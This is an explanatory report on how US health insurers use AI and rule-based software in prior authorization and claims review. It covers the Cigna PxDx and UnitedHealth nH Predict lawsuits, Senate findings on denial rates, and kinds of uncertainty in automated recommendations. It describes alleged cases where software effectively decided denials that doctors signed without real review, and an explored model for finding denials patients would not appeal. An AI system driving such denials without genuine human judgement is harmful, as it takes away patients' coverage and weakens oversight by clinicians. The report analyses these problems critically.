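# How AI Systems That Recommend Health Insurance Denials Should Handle Uncertainty and Defer to Human Reviewers

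## How insurers decide coverage requests and where AI is used

For many costly services, doctors in the United States must ask the patient's health insurer for approval first, and the insurer checks the request against the terms of the patient's plan before agreeing to pay. Insurers now use artificial intelligence at most stages of that check. Software sorts incoming requests, pulls facts out of medical records, summarises files for staff and approves simple cases, and some systems recommend denials. These recommendations can be wrong, and whether patients are wrongly denied coverage depends largely on how the system handles requests it cannot judge reliably and whether the person who takes over the case corrects its mistakes.

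Utilization review is an insurer's check that care is medically necessary, as defined by the plan's terms and written criteria. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, distinguishes the forms of review by their timing. Prior authorization is approval that the insurer requires before the care, concurrent review takes place while the patient is receiving it, and retrospective review takes place afterwards, when the bill arrives. An adverse determination, or denial, is a decision to refuse a request or to approve less than the doctor asked for, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

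### One request, from the hospital to the appeal

Suppose an 81-year-old woman has just had surgery for a broken hip, and her surgeon wants her to spend three weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that also offers daily nursing care and rehabilitation. She belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, through which a private insurer provides her benefits under Medicare, the federal programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. She will almost certainly need prior authorization for the stay. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), 99% of Medicare Advantage members need it for some services, most commonly expensive ones such as hospital and nursing-facility stays.

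The hospital sends the insurer a request with the surgeon's notes and the physiotherapist's assessment. At intake, staff or software check that she is a member, that the facility is in the plan's network and that the papers are complete. The insurer can deny the request at this stage, before anyone reviews the clinical evidence about her hip. MACPAC is the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Its report to Congress, *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), separates these administrative denials from clinical ones. An administrative denial means that the plan does not cover the service, that the provider is out of network or that the request is incomplete. A clinical denial means that the request does not meet the medical necessity criteria. If a request is incomplete, the insurer can instead pend it, which means holding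 it open while someone finds the missing records.

If the file passes intake, a nurse who works for the insurer usually checks it against written criteria to judge whether the patient needs skilled care every day and whether she could get it safely at home. A Medicare Advantage insurer may not apply stricter criteria than traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. If the nurse finds that the criteria are met, the nurse approves the stay. Nurses typically cannot deny a stay themselves, so they send the remaining cases to a medical director, a doctor on the insurer's staff.

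Federal regulations require a physician or other suitable health professional to review a case before a Medicare Advantage insurer issues a medical necessity denial (reproduced in FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 42. Public Health § 42.422.566 Organization determinations*). The reviewer must have a current licence, relevant expertise and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria.

Many insurers also offer the treating doctor a peer-to-peer call, a telephone conversation with the medical director. The doctor can add information missing from the file, for instance that the patient lives alone up two flights of stairs. The call can quickly correct a mistake if both are free at the same time.

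If the insurer still denies the request, it sends a denial letter. The regulation on notices, also on FindLaw, requires the letter to use readable language, give the specific reasons for the denial and explain how to appeal. A missed deadline also counts as an adverse determination, so an insurer cannot avoid an appeal by not responding.

The patient then has 65 days to ask the insurer to reconsider, according to *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, a guide on the government's Medicare website. The insurer has 30 days to answer an appeal over care she has not yet received, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger her health. The stay her surgeon asked for is shorter than 30 days, so only the 72-hour appeal is of much use in a case like hers.

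An insurer that upholds its own denial must automatically forward the case to an Independent Review Entity, a contractor with its own doctors to assess medical necessity, according to HHS's *Level 2 Appeals*. The contractor has been C2C Innovative Solutions since May 1, 2026, according to *Medicare Managed Care Appeals & Grievances*, a page from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. Further appeals go to an administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court.

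Patients with other kinds of insurance have less protection. People with private coverage have a right to external review by a body independent of the plan. However, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that upheld denials are not automatically sent to external review in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where people buy their own insurance. The same is true of Medicaid plans run by private insurers.

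After approving care, an insurer may continue to review it while the patient receives it, which is called concurrent review. For example, it may authorize the first week or so in the nursing facility and then ask for progress notes. If it decides on day 12 that the patient no longer needs to be there, that is also a denial, and the same regulation entitles her to a written notice.

### Deadlines and volume

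Since January 1, 2026, a CMS rule has given insurers 72 hours to decide urgent requests and seven calendar days to decide standard ones (CMS, 2024). These limits apply to Medicare Advantage, where insurers previously had 14 days for standard requests, and to Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program. They do not apply to drugs or to plans on the federal marketplace, which still have 15 days for a standard request. Since the same date, insurers under the rule have also had to give the provider a specific reason for each denial.

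Insurers have some room to hold a difficult case open. The Medicare Advantage regulation lets an insurer take up to 14 more days if the patient asks for them, if evidence from an out-of-network provider might change a decision to deny, or if circumstances are unusual. In the last two cases, the delay must be in the patient's interest. *We're Reducing Prior Authorization Response Times for Medicare Members* (2025), a notice from Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Oklahoma, describes the grounds more loosely, allowing an extension when the insurer has asked for additional clinical information. The notice also applies the seven-day limit to concurrent review.

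Insurers make most decisions well within the time limit. In 2025, the median Medicare Advantage response time was about a day for standard requests and under ten hours for urgent ones, according to KFF. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, and insurers do not have to publish the range.

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million coverage requests in 2024, or about 145,000 a day, for some 33 million members. KFF found that they approved 48.7 million in full and denied 4.1 million, or 7.7%, wholly or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those (about 380,000). Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so. A reversal may mean that the first decision was wrong or that a missing document turned up later, so the overturn rate doesn't measure how many denials were wrong.

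A denial rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often an insurer requires prior authorization. In 2024, UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance Health denied 4.2%, but Elevance handled 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth handled 1.0. Each company therefore issued about 13 denials per hundred members.

For 2025, KFF collected the percentages that insurers now have to post on their own websites. It reported that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that were appealed. These figures are not comparable with the 2024 counts, so they do not show that denials rose by half in a year. The 2024 counts remain the better guide to scale, because the 2025 figures cover six large insurers and weight each by its membership, since most did not publish the number of requests. That gives a lot of weight to UnitedHealth, which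 has many members, few requests per member and a high denial rate.

### What the software gives the reviewer

MACPAC sorts the tools by how they reach a result. The oldest are fixed rules, which are chains of if-then statements that a person wrote in advance. A rule might approve seven days in a nursing facility if the patient had hip surgery within the past month and cannot walk without help. These rules usually either approve a request or send it to the next reviewer, such as a nurse, or a pharmacist if the request is for a drug. Most of the automation that states and Medicaid insurers described to MACPAC used fixed rules, most often for requests such as scans, medical equipment, dental care and drugs. Simple rules can still cause harm. One patient advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in a state's algorithm had led to denials of care for large numbers of people.

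Predictive models use patterns found in past cases, rather than rules written by people, to forecast a new case. The output is a score, such as the probability that a request will be approved or the number of days a patient is likely to need in the facility. The score's meaning depends on the records used to train the model. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that a tool trained on an insurer's past decisions can treat old denials as correct and repeat them. If such a tool gives the hip patient a 90% chance of denial, that is an estimate of how likely this insurer would have been to refuse her, and she may still meet the coverage rules.

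In prior authorization, language models, the technology behind chatbots, turn faxed notes into searchable records, answer staff questions about a coverage manual and draft letters. They also summarize long medical files, and these summaries are probably the output that matters most to a reviewer. A summary usually comes without a confidence score, and it can mislead by leaving something out. For example, if it omits that a patient lives alone, a nurse who reads only the summary won't know.

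Any of these tools can also produce a recommendation, such as "criteria not met", and insurers can chain them together. For example, a language model might extract the patient's walking ability from the therapist's notes, and a fixed rule might then apply the criteria to it. If the model misreads the notes, the rule can turn that error into a result that looks certain.

Most insurers say they don't let software deny care. With one exception, the states and plans that told MACPAC they automate decisions described systems that may approve a request or send it to a human but may not deny it. The exception was a state whose system issues administrative denials, for example when a request is incomplete, and tells the provider to resubmit. These accounts come from the states and plans themselves, and outsiders have little means of checking them because no federal rule requires states to ask Medicaid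 insurers whether or how they automate prior authorization.

### How many insurers use AI

The best evidence on adoption is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, which reports a survey by insurance regulators in 16 states. Of the 93 companies that answered, 78 (84%) used AI for some purpose, which could be anything from marketing to fraud detection. The survey left out fixed scorecards and ordinary preset algorithms, so it mostly misses the rule-based tools that MACPAC found to be most common.

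For prior authorization, Mello and colleagues give a figure of 37%, while the regulators' own summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), puts the share of companies with AI in production at 29%. Both figures seem to come from the same row of the survey, in which 18 companies said they already had such AI in production and 16 expected to within a year. Together, these are 34 of 93 companies, or 37%. Adding the same two groups also reproduces Mello and colleagues' figures for claims processing (44%) and utilization management (56%). The 29% matches 18 of the 62 answers that gave any date. The 37% therefore appears to include companies that did not yet use the technology but expected to within a year.

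Even the figure of 18 is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same survey, 29 of the 76 companies that sell individual policies said they had AI in production to review prior authorizations for approval. Companies had to answer by January 2025, and the plans they described for using AI suggest that use is higher now. In January 2026, the federal government began a pilot in six states in which technology companies use AI to help decide prior authorization requests for selected services in traditional Medicare.

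Among the sellers of individual policies in the survey, 52 (68%) were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for possible approval, and only nine (12%) for possible denial. Four of those nine had it in production. Insurers' written comments to NAIC fit this pattern. One described a model meant to approve a request or send it for normal human review, "NOT to deny authorizations".

Those answers do not rule out AI influence on denials, however. Another company wrote that its drug-benefit contractor runs machine learning on every request and that a human makes any denial. Such an insurer could truthfully report no AI denials, even if the human reviewer sees the software's low score or unfavourable summary of a request before denying it.

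## When a recommendation is in effect a denial, and what the lawsuits show

A recommendation is in effect a decision if the outcome follows it no matter what is in the patient's file. One test is to imagine the same recommendation attached to a different file. Suppose the software marks the hip patient's request "criteria not met", but her file plainly shows that she needs skilled care every day. A reviewer who is really deciding would approve the stay. If the denial would go out anyway, the software has made the decision, even though a doctor signs it.

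The test measures how much the software influences the decision. Whether the decision is correct doesn't matter, since software and doctors can both decide cases well or badly. The type of software doesn't matter either, because a simple if-then rule can settle a case as completely as a language model can.

When a doctor signs denials in batches without opening the files, nothing in the files can change the outcome. The software decides all of these cases, even those where its recommendation is correct.

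The case is less clear when an employer tells a case manager to keep stays close to a predicted discharge date. She reads the therapist's notes and can ask for more time, so the patient's file has some effect on the decision. But the target also pushes her toward the prediction, whatever the patient's condition. If she has to stay within 1% of a predicted 14-day stay, her margin is about three hours. If the target applies to the average across her patients, she can give one of them two extra days only by taking two days from others. How much the prediction determines the length of a stay depends on how tight the target is and what happens to her if she misses it.

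When a reviewer reads the whole file and agrees with the software, the agreement alone doesn't show whether she would have reached the same conclusion without the recommendation or whether it shaped how she read the notes. A reviewer who agrees 98% of the time could be rubber-stamping, or the tool could be right 98% of the time. Telling these apart requires looking at what she does when the recommendation is wrong, as experiments on reviewers try to do.

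### The European ruling on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lenders it supplied made the decisions. EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When the law allows such decisions, it generally gives the person the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

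The court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's final step counted as a decision, because the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency and the bank would usually not know how the agency had calculated the score.

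This standard covers more cases than the test above, because a lender can draw strongly on a score and still look at other evidence. The batch-signing doctor clearly meets it, and the case manager with a tight target probably does too. The reviewer who reads and agrees may or may not, and the ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The ruling does not bind American insurers, and American courts have instead had to decide the narrower question of whether the insurer kept the promises in its own plan documents.

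### Cigna's batches

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of the news organisation ProPublica, describes doctors much like the batch-signing doctor. The insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills after treatment. Each bill had one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis. PxDx checked whether the diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. Cigna paid the bill if the diagnosis was listed, and otherwise put it in a batch for a company doctor to deny on medical grounds.

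ProPublica reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical record in that time, so if the figure is right, PxDx determined the outcomes and the patients' records did not affect them. Some of the mismatched pairs would also have failed a careful review, but the reporting does not show how many.

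Cigna disputes the description. It says that PxDx is simple sorting technology that matches codes and involves no algorithm, artificial intelligence or machine learning. It also says that the review does not deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, which is fair, although the patient may be left with the bill. The claim that PxDx involves no algorithm is hard to accept, since a fixed procedure for comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. PxDx belongs with the rule-based tools that MACPAC found to be most common. Cigna's claim that PxDx is not AI is more plausible, but it matters more to the patient whether anyone considered her record before refusing to pay.

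Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other members sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Cigna had refused to pay for ultrasound scans that Kisting-Leung's doctor ordered because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The plaintiffs relied on plan wording under which a medical director determines medical necessity, and Drozd accepted that they had plausibly alleged a breach of that wording. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked.

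The case is now at the class certification stage, where the plaintiffs ask to represent everyone whose claims PxDx affected. Under the court's *Minute Order* (2026) of April 29, their motion was due on October 15, 2026. Cigna's opposition is due on December 23 and the plaintiffs' reply on February 24, 2027.

In July 2023, the US Department of Labor also sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs health plans for employers, alleging that it had denied claims in bulk without judging them individually. According to the department, UMR denied emergency-room claims on the basis of diagnosis codes, and for several years denied all claims for urine drug screening without assessing medical necessity. Diagnosis codes are a poor basis for deciding emergency claims because the legal test is whether a sensible person with the patient's symptoms would have feared an emergency. Someone who goes to hospital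 with crushing chest pain may be diagnosed with indigestion. UMR settled, so the allegations never went to trial.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case manager example is closer to *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. The plaintiffs are Medicare Advantage members or their estates. UnitedHealth refused or cut off the members' coverage for care after a hospital stay, and the plaintiffs say a prediction tool called nH Predict made those decisions. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which has managed this kind of care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans since July 2019. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020.

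The fullest account of nH Predict comes from a sworn declaration by Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). For a patient in a skilled nursing facility, the tool estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function they are likely to regain, how intensive their therapy will be, how much help they will need at home and how likely they are to return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went after discharge. It bases all this on past stays in nursing facilities. Druga mentions no margin of error for any of the estimates.

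By her account, a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, follows the patient during the stay. The coordinator uses nH Predict to help plan the discharge, for example by arranging home care, and to help set the date of the next medical necessity review. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators may approve care but not deny it. Only a medical director may end coverage, she says, and must apply Medicare's criteria. About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays, another 460 staff handle prior authorization, and about 122 medical directors take the cases that either group refers.

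On this account, nH Predict never denies anything, but it can still affect who faces a possible denial and when. Suppose it predicts 12 days for the hip patient, whose surgeon wants three weeks. The coordinator might schedule a review for day 11, and a medical director might then end her coverage. If the tool had predicted 25 days, she might have gone home before anyone questioned the stay. UnitedHealth answers that Medicare requires periodic assessments in nursing facilities and that the coordinator uses clinical judgement to set the schedule. The required assessments and the coordinator's judgement limit the tool's influence but don't remove it.

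The plaintiffs' lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), go much further in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, arguing that the tool's recommendations dictate coverage and that UnitedHealth disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from them. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT had reported in November 2023 that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. If the plaintiffs can prove their claims, the rule that coordinators may not deny care protects patients much less. A coordinator under that pressure can refer a patient on the predicted date, and the referral signals to the medical director that a colleague who knows the patient could not justify more time.

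Riebel and colleagues say that coordinators also recommend when to issue the notice that ends coverage, while UnitedHealth says that medical directors make that decision. There may therefore be two recommendations, one from the software to the coordinator and one from the coordinator to the medical director. The medical director could review the coordinator's recommendation carefully without knowing how much of it came from the software.

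UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies these allegations. It even denies the paragraph that the court summarizes as saying nH Predict compares a patient with similar patients and recommends an estimated amount of care. Yet Druga's declaration confirms most of that description, saying the tool estimates length of stay from the experience of similar members. The disagreement is probably over "recommending", because UnitedHealth treats the output as a forecast of how long a patient will stay, while the plaintiffs treat it as a limit on how long UnitedHealth will pay.

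#### Reports sent with prior authorization requests

Druga states that from 2019 until May 2023, naviHealth's staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a prior authorization request for a nursing facility to a medical director. This concession matters more than UnitedHealth's brief suggests, because it means that for almost four years naviHealth's own procedure produced a forecast just as a doctor was about to decide whether to refuse admission.

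According to the brief, which cites Druga's declaration, medical directors "never relied on nH Predict" in refusing such requests. The cited paragraph describes the practice of running the reports and its end, but contains no statement that the doctors never relied on them. In the paragraph before, Druga, an executive who runs clinical operations, does swear that naviHealth does not use the tool or its reports to deny care. But a present-tense statement about company practice can't settle whether a forecast of an eight-day stay affected a particular doctor in 2021.

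The May 2023 date could also weaken one plaintiff's case. UnitedHealth admits that it denied prior authorization for William Hull's nursing care on July 24, 2023. If Druga's date is right, nobody should have run an nH Predict report for his request. The other plaintiffs mostly complain about stays that UnitedHealth first approved and then stopped covering. Riebel and colleagues list ten of these, covered for about 8 to 19 days. Gene Lokken, who had broken his leg and ankle, lost coverage after about 19 days.

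UnitedHealth's position also seems to have become more detailed. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records that the company denied "any use of nH Predict", and cites a footnote in the company's 2024 reply brief. UnitedHealth may have meant only that it did not use the tool to decide coverage, which is what it says now.

#### The claims that survived

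That opinion, issued by Judge John Tunheim on February 13, 2025, dismissed most of the case. Medicare members normally have to complete every level of appeal before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them, partly because they alleged that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins an appeal, and pays the few claims that get near the end of the process so that no court can review them. He assumed these allegations were true for the purposes of the motion, without finding that they were.

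The judge then dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces state law on the same subject. The five were unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, and claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes. To decide the bad-faith claim, for instance, the court would have had to judge whether using nH Predict to deny care was reasonable, and Medicare's rules already govern how insurers make coverage decisions.

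The claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith survived. In its plan documents, UnitedHealth tells members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on their care and doesn't mention AI. Tunheim reasoned that a court doesn't need to apply Medicare's rules to check whether the company kept that promise. He confirmed in June 2025 that the claims cover only breaches of the plan documents.

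The case therefore depends almost entirely on the difference between recommending a denial and deciding one. A win for the plaintiffs would show that UnitedHealth did not keep its word about who decides. Neither side's win would show whether the patients medically needed more days in a nursing facility.

The contract wording is also open to argument, because a doctor who signs whatever the software proposes does formally make the decision. The plaintiffs need the court to read "make decisions" as requiring some independent judgement, and no court has yet ruled on that reading in this case.

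The plaintiffs' best-known allegation is that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is actually the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed. The allegation dates from the original 2023 complaint, and no court has found it to be true. Potter (2026) complained in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that it was circulating online as breaking news in late September 2026.

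#### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

The most useful evidence may come from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of March 9, in which Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided which internal documents the plaintiffs may see. UnitedHealth had argued that the request for the names of nH Predict's developers rested on a "faulty premise", because the tool does not make coverage decisions. Elkins replied that the lawsuit has yet to settle whether it does, so UnitedHealth's argument is no reason to withhold the evidence.

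| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of nursing-facility care | Policies, procedures and training material since January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where it does not use the tool |
| nH Predict | Internal discussion of the tool, its design goals and expected benefits, and its developers' names | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
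| Finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | The general value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Discipline records for all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

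UnitedHealth must also name everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict, and the coordinators and medical directors who handled notices ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

The staff records are the most direct evidence of whether nH Predict decides cases. If they show that coordinators regularly kept patients in care well past the predicted date without consequences, the tool was probably giving advice. If coordinators who did so received poor evaluations or lost their jobs, the plaintiffs' account becomes much more credible. The withheld source code and data matter less for the contract claims, but they would be very important for determining how accurate the predictions are and whether the tool is less reliable for some patients than for others. This lawsuit may never resolve those questions.

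Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days to hand over the records, then extended the deadline to April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The company's lawyers blamed the delay on the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years. Elkins later allowed another short delay in *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

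#### The dispute over damages and the current schedule

In August 2026 the two sides argued about a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which UnitedHealth Group asked to add in its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026). Under this doctrine, courts generally refuse to second-guess a price filed with a regulator by awarding damages. The plaintiffs say members overpaid, because their premiums were meant to buy review by clinicians and they got nH Predict instead. UnitedHealth wants to argue that a court may not recalculate those premiums, because Medicare Advantage insurers submit their bids to CMS each year.

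*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth had told the plaintiffs in writing on May 14 that it planned to use this defence, but did not ask the court until August 10. Elkins allowed the amendment at a hearing on September 1, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), and UnitedHealth filed its new answer three days later. The defence threatens the plaintiffs' main way of calculating losses for a whole class, though they also seek ordinary compensation for the alleged breaches. The defence has no bearing on who decided their cases.

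No court has yet certified a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set December 31, 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs' class certification motion and about December 6, 2027 as the trial-ready date. At the September hearing, Elkins moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence back a month, to October 14, and told both sides to propose changes to the other dates, so the deadline for the class certification motion may have moved too.

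naviHealth also serves insurers other than UnitedHealth. In December 2023, members of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans filed a similar suit in federal court in Kentucky, alleging that Humana also used nH Predict to cut off care that their doctors considered necessary. If both suits reach the evidence stage, they could show whether the two insurers gave the tool's forecasts different weight. Such a difference would reflect the insurers' management more than the software.

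### Denial rates in the Senate investigation

Both sides in the Minnesota case, and Elkins, have had to address *Refusal of Recovery*, a Senate report from October 2024. The majority staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote it after obtaining internal documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorization of post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Riebel and colleagues start from the 2019 rate of 8.7% and argue that denials more than doubled once UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

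The denial rate rose after UnitedHealth started using nH Predict in July 2019, but this is weak evidence that the tool caused the increase. The rate rose by only about two percentage points between 2019 and 2020. It rose by almost twelve over the next two years, after the company had bought naviHealth and while the pandemic was disrupting both hospital care and insurers' approval rules. The figures also include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where, according to Druga, naviHealth does not use the tool. They count refusals of admission, whereas most of the named plaintiffs lost coverage partway through a stay. Elkins cited the increase as a reason to let the plaintiffs see more documents, a decision that requires much less proof than finding nH Predict responsible.

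The internal documents are more informative about how software affects reviewers. In 2021, according to minutes that the subcommittee obtained, a UnitedHealthcare committee considered a tool to help staff handle prior authorization requests. In testing, staff processed cases faster and denied a larger share of them. According to the minutes, the extra denials occurred because the tool found evidence against approval that the original review had missed.

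That explanation could be correct, in which case the tool prevented some mistaken approvals. Or the software may have drawn reviewers' attention to the unfavourable parts of each file, and they gave those parts too much weight. Either could explain a higher denial rate. To find out which happened, UnitedHealthcare would have needed doctors who had not seen the tool's output to re-examine the additional denials, but the minutes record only speed and the share denied.

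The report also describes a UnitedHealthcare working group that met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which post-acute denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to identify doubtful denials, those likely to be overturned on appeal, and have a second doctor review them before the denial letter goes out. It could also use the model to find doubtful denials that patients are unlikely to challenge. The report does not establish that UnitedHealthcare used it for either purpose.

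The claim that AI produces denial rates "16 times higher" than normal also comes from the subcommittee. The American Medical Association popularised it in February 2025, when it announced a survey of doctors and wrote that insurers' AI tools had been accused of denial rates in some cases 16 times higher than is typical. The Senate figure behind it compares two of Humana's own rates. In 2022, Humana denied prior authorization requests for post-acute care more than 16 times as often as prior authorization requests overall. For UnitedHealthcare and CVS, the ratio was about three.

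That comparison doesn't include a denial rate without AI. An insurer using only paper files and human reviewers could produce the same ratio by refusing 1% of all requests and 16% of requests for nursing and rehabilitation stays. Long stays are expensive, and the criteria for them leave more to judgement than those for a routine scan, so some gap is likely even without AI. Humana's 16-fold gap, compared with a threefold gap at two other insurers, is a good reason to examine its practices, but it doesn't measure the effect of software.

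No study has compared the rate of wrongful denials with and without automation. The lawsuits and the Senate documents give good reason to suspect that software has sometimes decided cases that a clinician was supposed to decide. They can't show whether the same insurers' staff would have issued fewer wrongful denials without it.

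## What a system can be uncertain about

Software that reviews coverage requests can be uncertain for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. If the hospital forgot to attach a document, someone should ask for it, but more documents from the hospital won't help if doctors disagree about whether a treatment works.

### Five sources of doubt

A missing record is the easiest problem to fix. Without the physiotherapist's assessment, nobody can tell from the hip patient's file whether she needs skilled care every day, so the insurer should put the request on hold and ask for the assessment. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which simulates healthcare workflows to test AI agents, gives the insurer's nurse this option. The system may also lack facts about the patient's insurance. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) gives the example of an appeal that would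 succeed under Medicare's rules but fail under New York Medicaid's. Even a system that interprets the medical notes correctly can't predict the outcome without knowing which plan applies.

A criterion can be vague even when the patient's file is complete. For example, an insurer may need to decide whether a patient could get her care safely at home when her daughter can stay with her at night but works during the day. The answer depends on how the insurer interprets its own rule. A human should make that interpretation and write it down, so that the next patient in this position gets the same answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test in which AI systems investigate hospital records, uses the verdict "Lack of Data" for incomplete files and "Medically Ambiguous" for vague criteria.

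Sometimes the patient's file and the coverage rule are both clear, but the medical evidence is in dispute. Injections of hyaluronic acid, a lubricating gel, into arthritic knees are an example. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed and approval as largely at the insurer's discretion. A specialist in joint disease should judge whether the injections are reasonable for the particular patient.

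A case may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. Few past nursing-facility patients are likely to have had both a broken hip and an amputated leg, but a model will still predict a length of stay for a patient who has both. Mello and colleagues also warn that training data may not reflect recent policy changes. If an insurer stopped requiring a trial of home therapy in January, a model trained on last year's decisions could keep recommending denials for patients who now qualify. In both situations, past cases are a poor guide, so the system should abstain and a human should decide under the current policy.

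Even an accurate average can be wrong for an individual. If ten patients with similar hip fractures need 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20 and 25 days in a nursing facility, the average is 14 days, but four of them need longer, and one needs 11 days more. A tool such as nH Predict could predict that average correctly without showing a reviewer which of the ten patients is in front of her. The forecast can help with planning, but the reviewer has to use the patient's own progress notes to decide whether the patient still needs care. Past stays are also an imperfect record of need, because some may have ended when an insurer stopped paying.

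Medicare's rules reflect this gap between the group and the individual. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) reports that CMS requires Medicare Advantage insurers to base medical necessity decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. CMS guidance lets algorithms assist with that judgement but not replace it.

A well-calibrated tool, meaning one whose stated confidence closely matches its actual accuracy, may still reveal little about an individual patient, because calibration is measured across groups of patients who receive the same output. If 8% of requests fail the criteria, a tool that gave every request an 8% chance of failing would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not distinguish the requests that fail from those that pass.

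### What a single confidence score hides

Any of these problems could produce an output of "criteria not met, 60% confidence". A reviewer who sees only the 60% doesn't know whether to call the hospital, look up the policy or find a specialist. If the insurer sends every request below 80% to the same doctor, the doctor has to work out what is wrong before acting on it. Some doubtful cases won't reach the doctor at all, because the system may give a high score to a forecast based on thousands of similar patients.

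A score for the most likely answer also leaves out what the alternatives are. Humpherys and Jones imagine a patient with chest discomfort whose doctor requests a CT scan of the blood vessels. A model gives a 52% probability to acid reflux and 18% to muscle pain, both nearly harmless. The other 30% belongs to three dangerous conditions: acute coronary syndrome (18%), a clot in the lungs (8%) and a tear in the aorta (4%). With the paper's illustrative figures for how often each condition leads to death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, the patient's overall risk is

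0.70 × 0.1% + 0.18 × 15% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.04 × 50% ≈ 5.6%.

If the insurer covers the scan for anyone whose risk is at least 2%, she qualifies. A rule based only on the most likely diagnosis would use the 0.1% risk associated with reflux and deny the scan. That denial would be wrong even if the model correctly identified reflux as the most likely cause.

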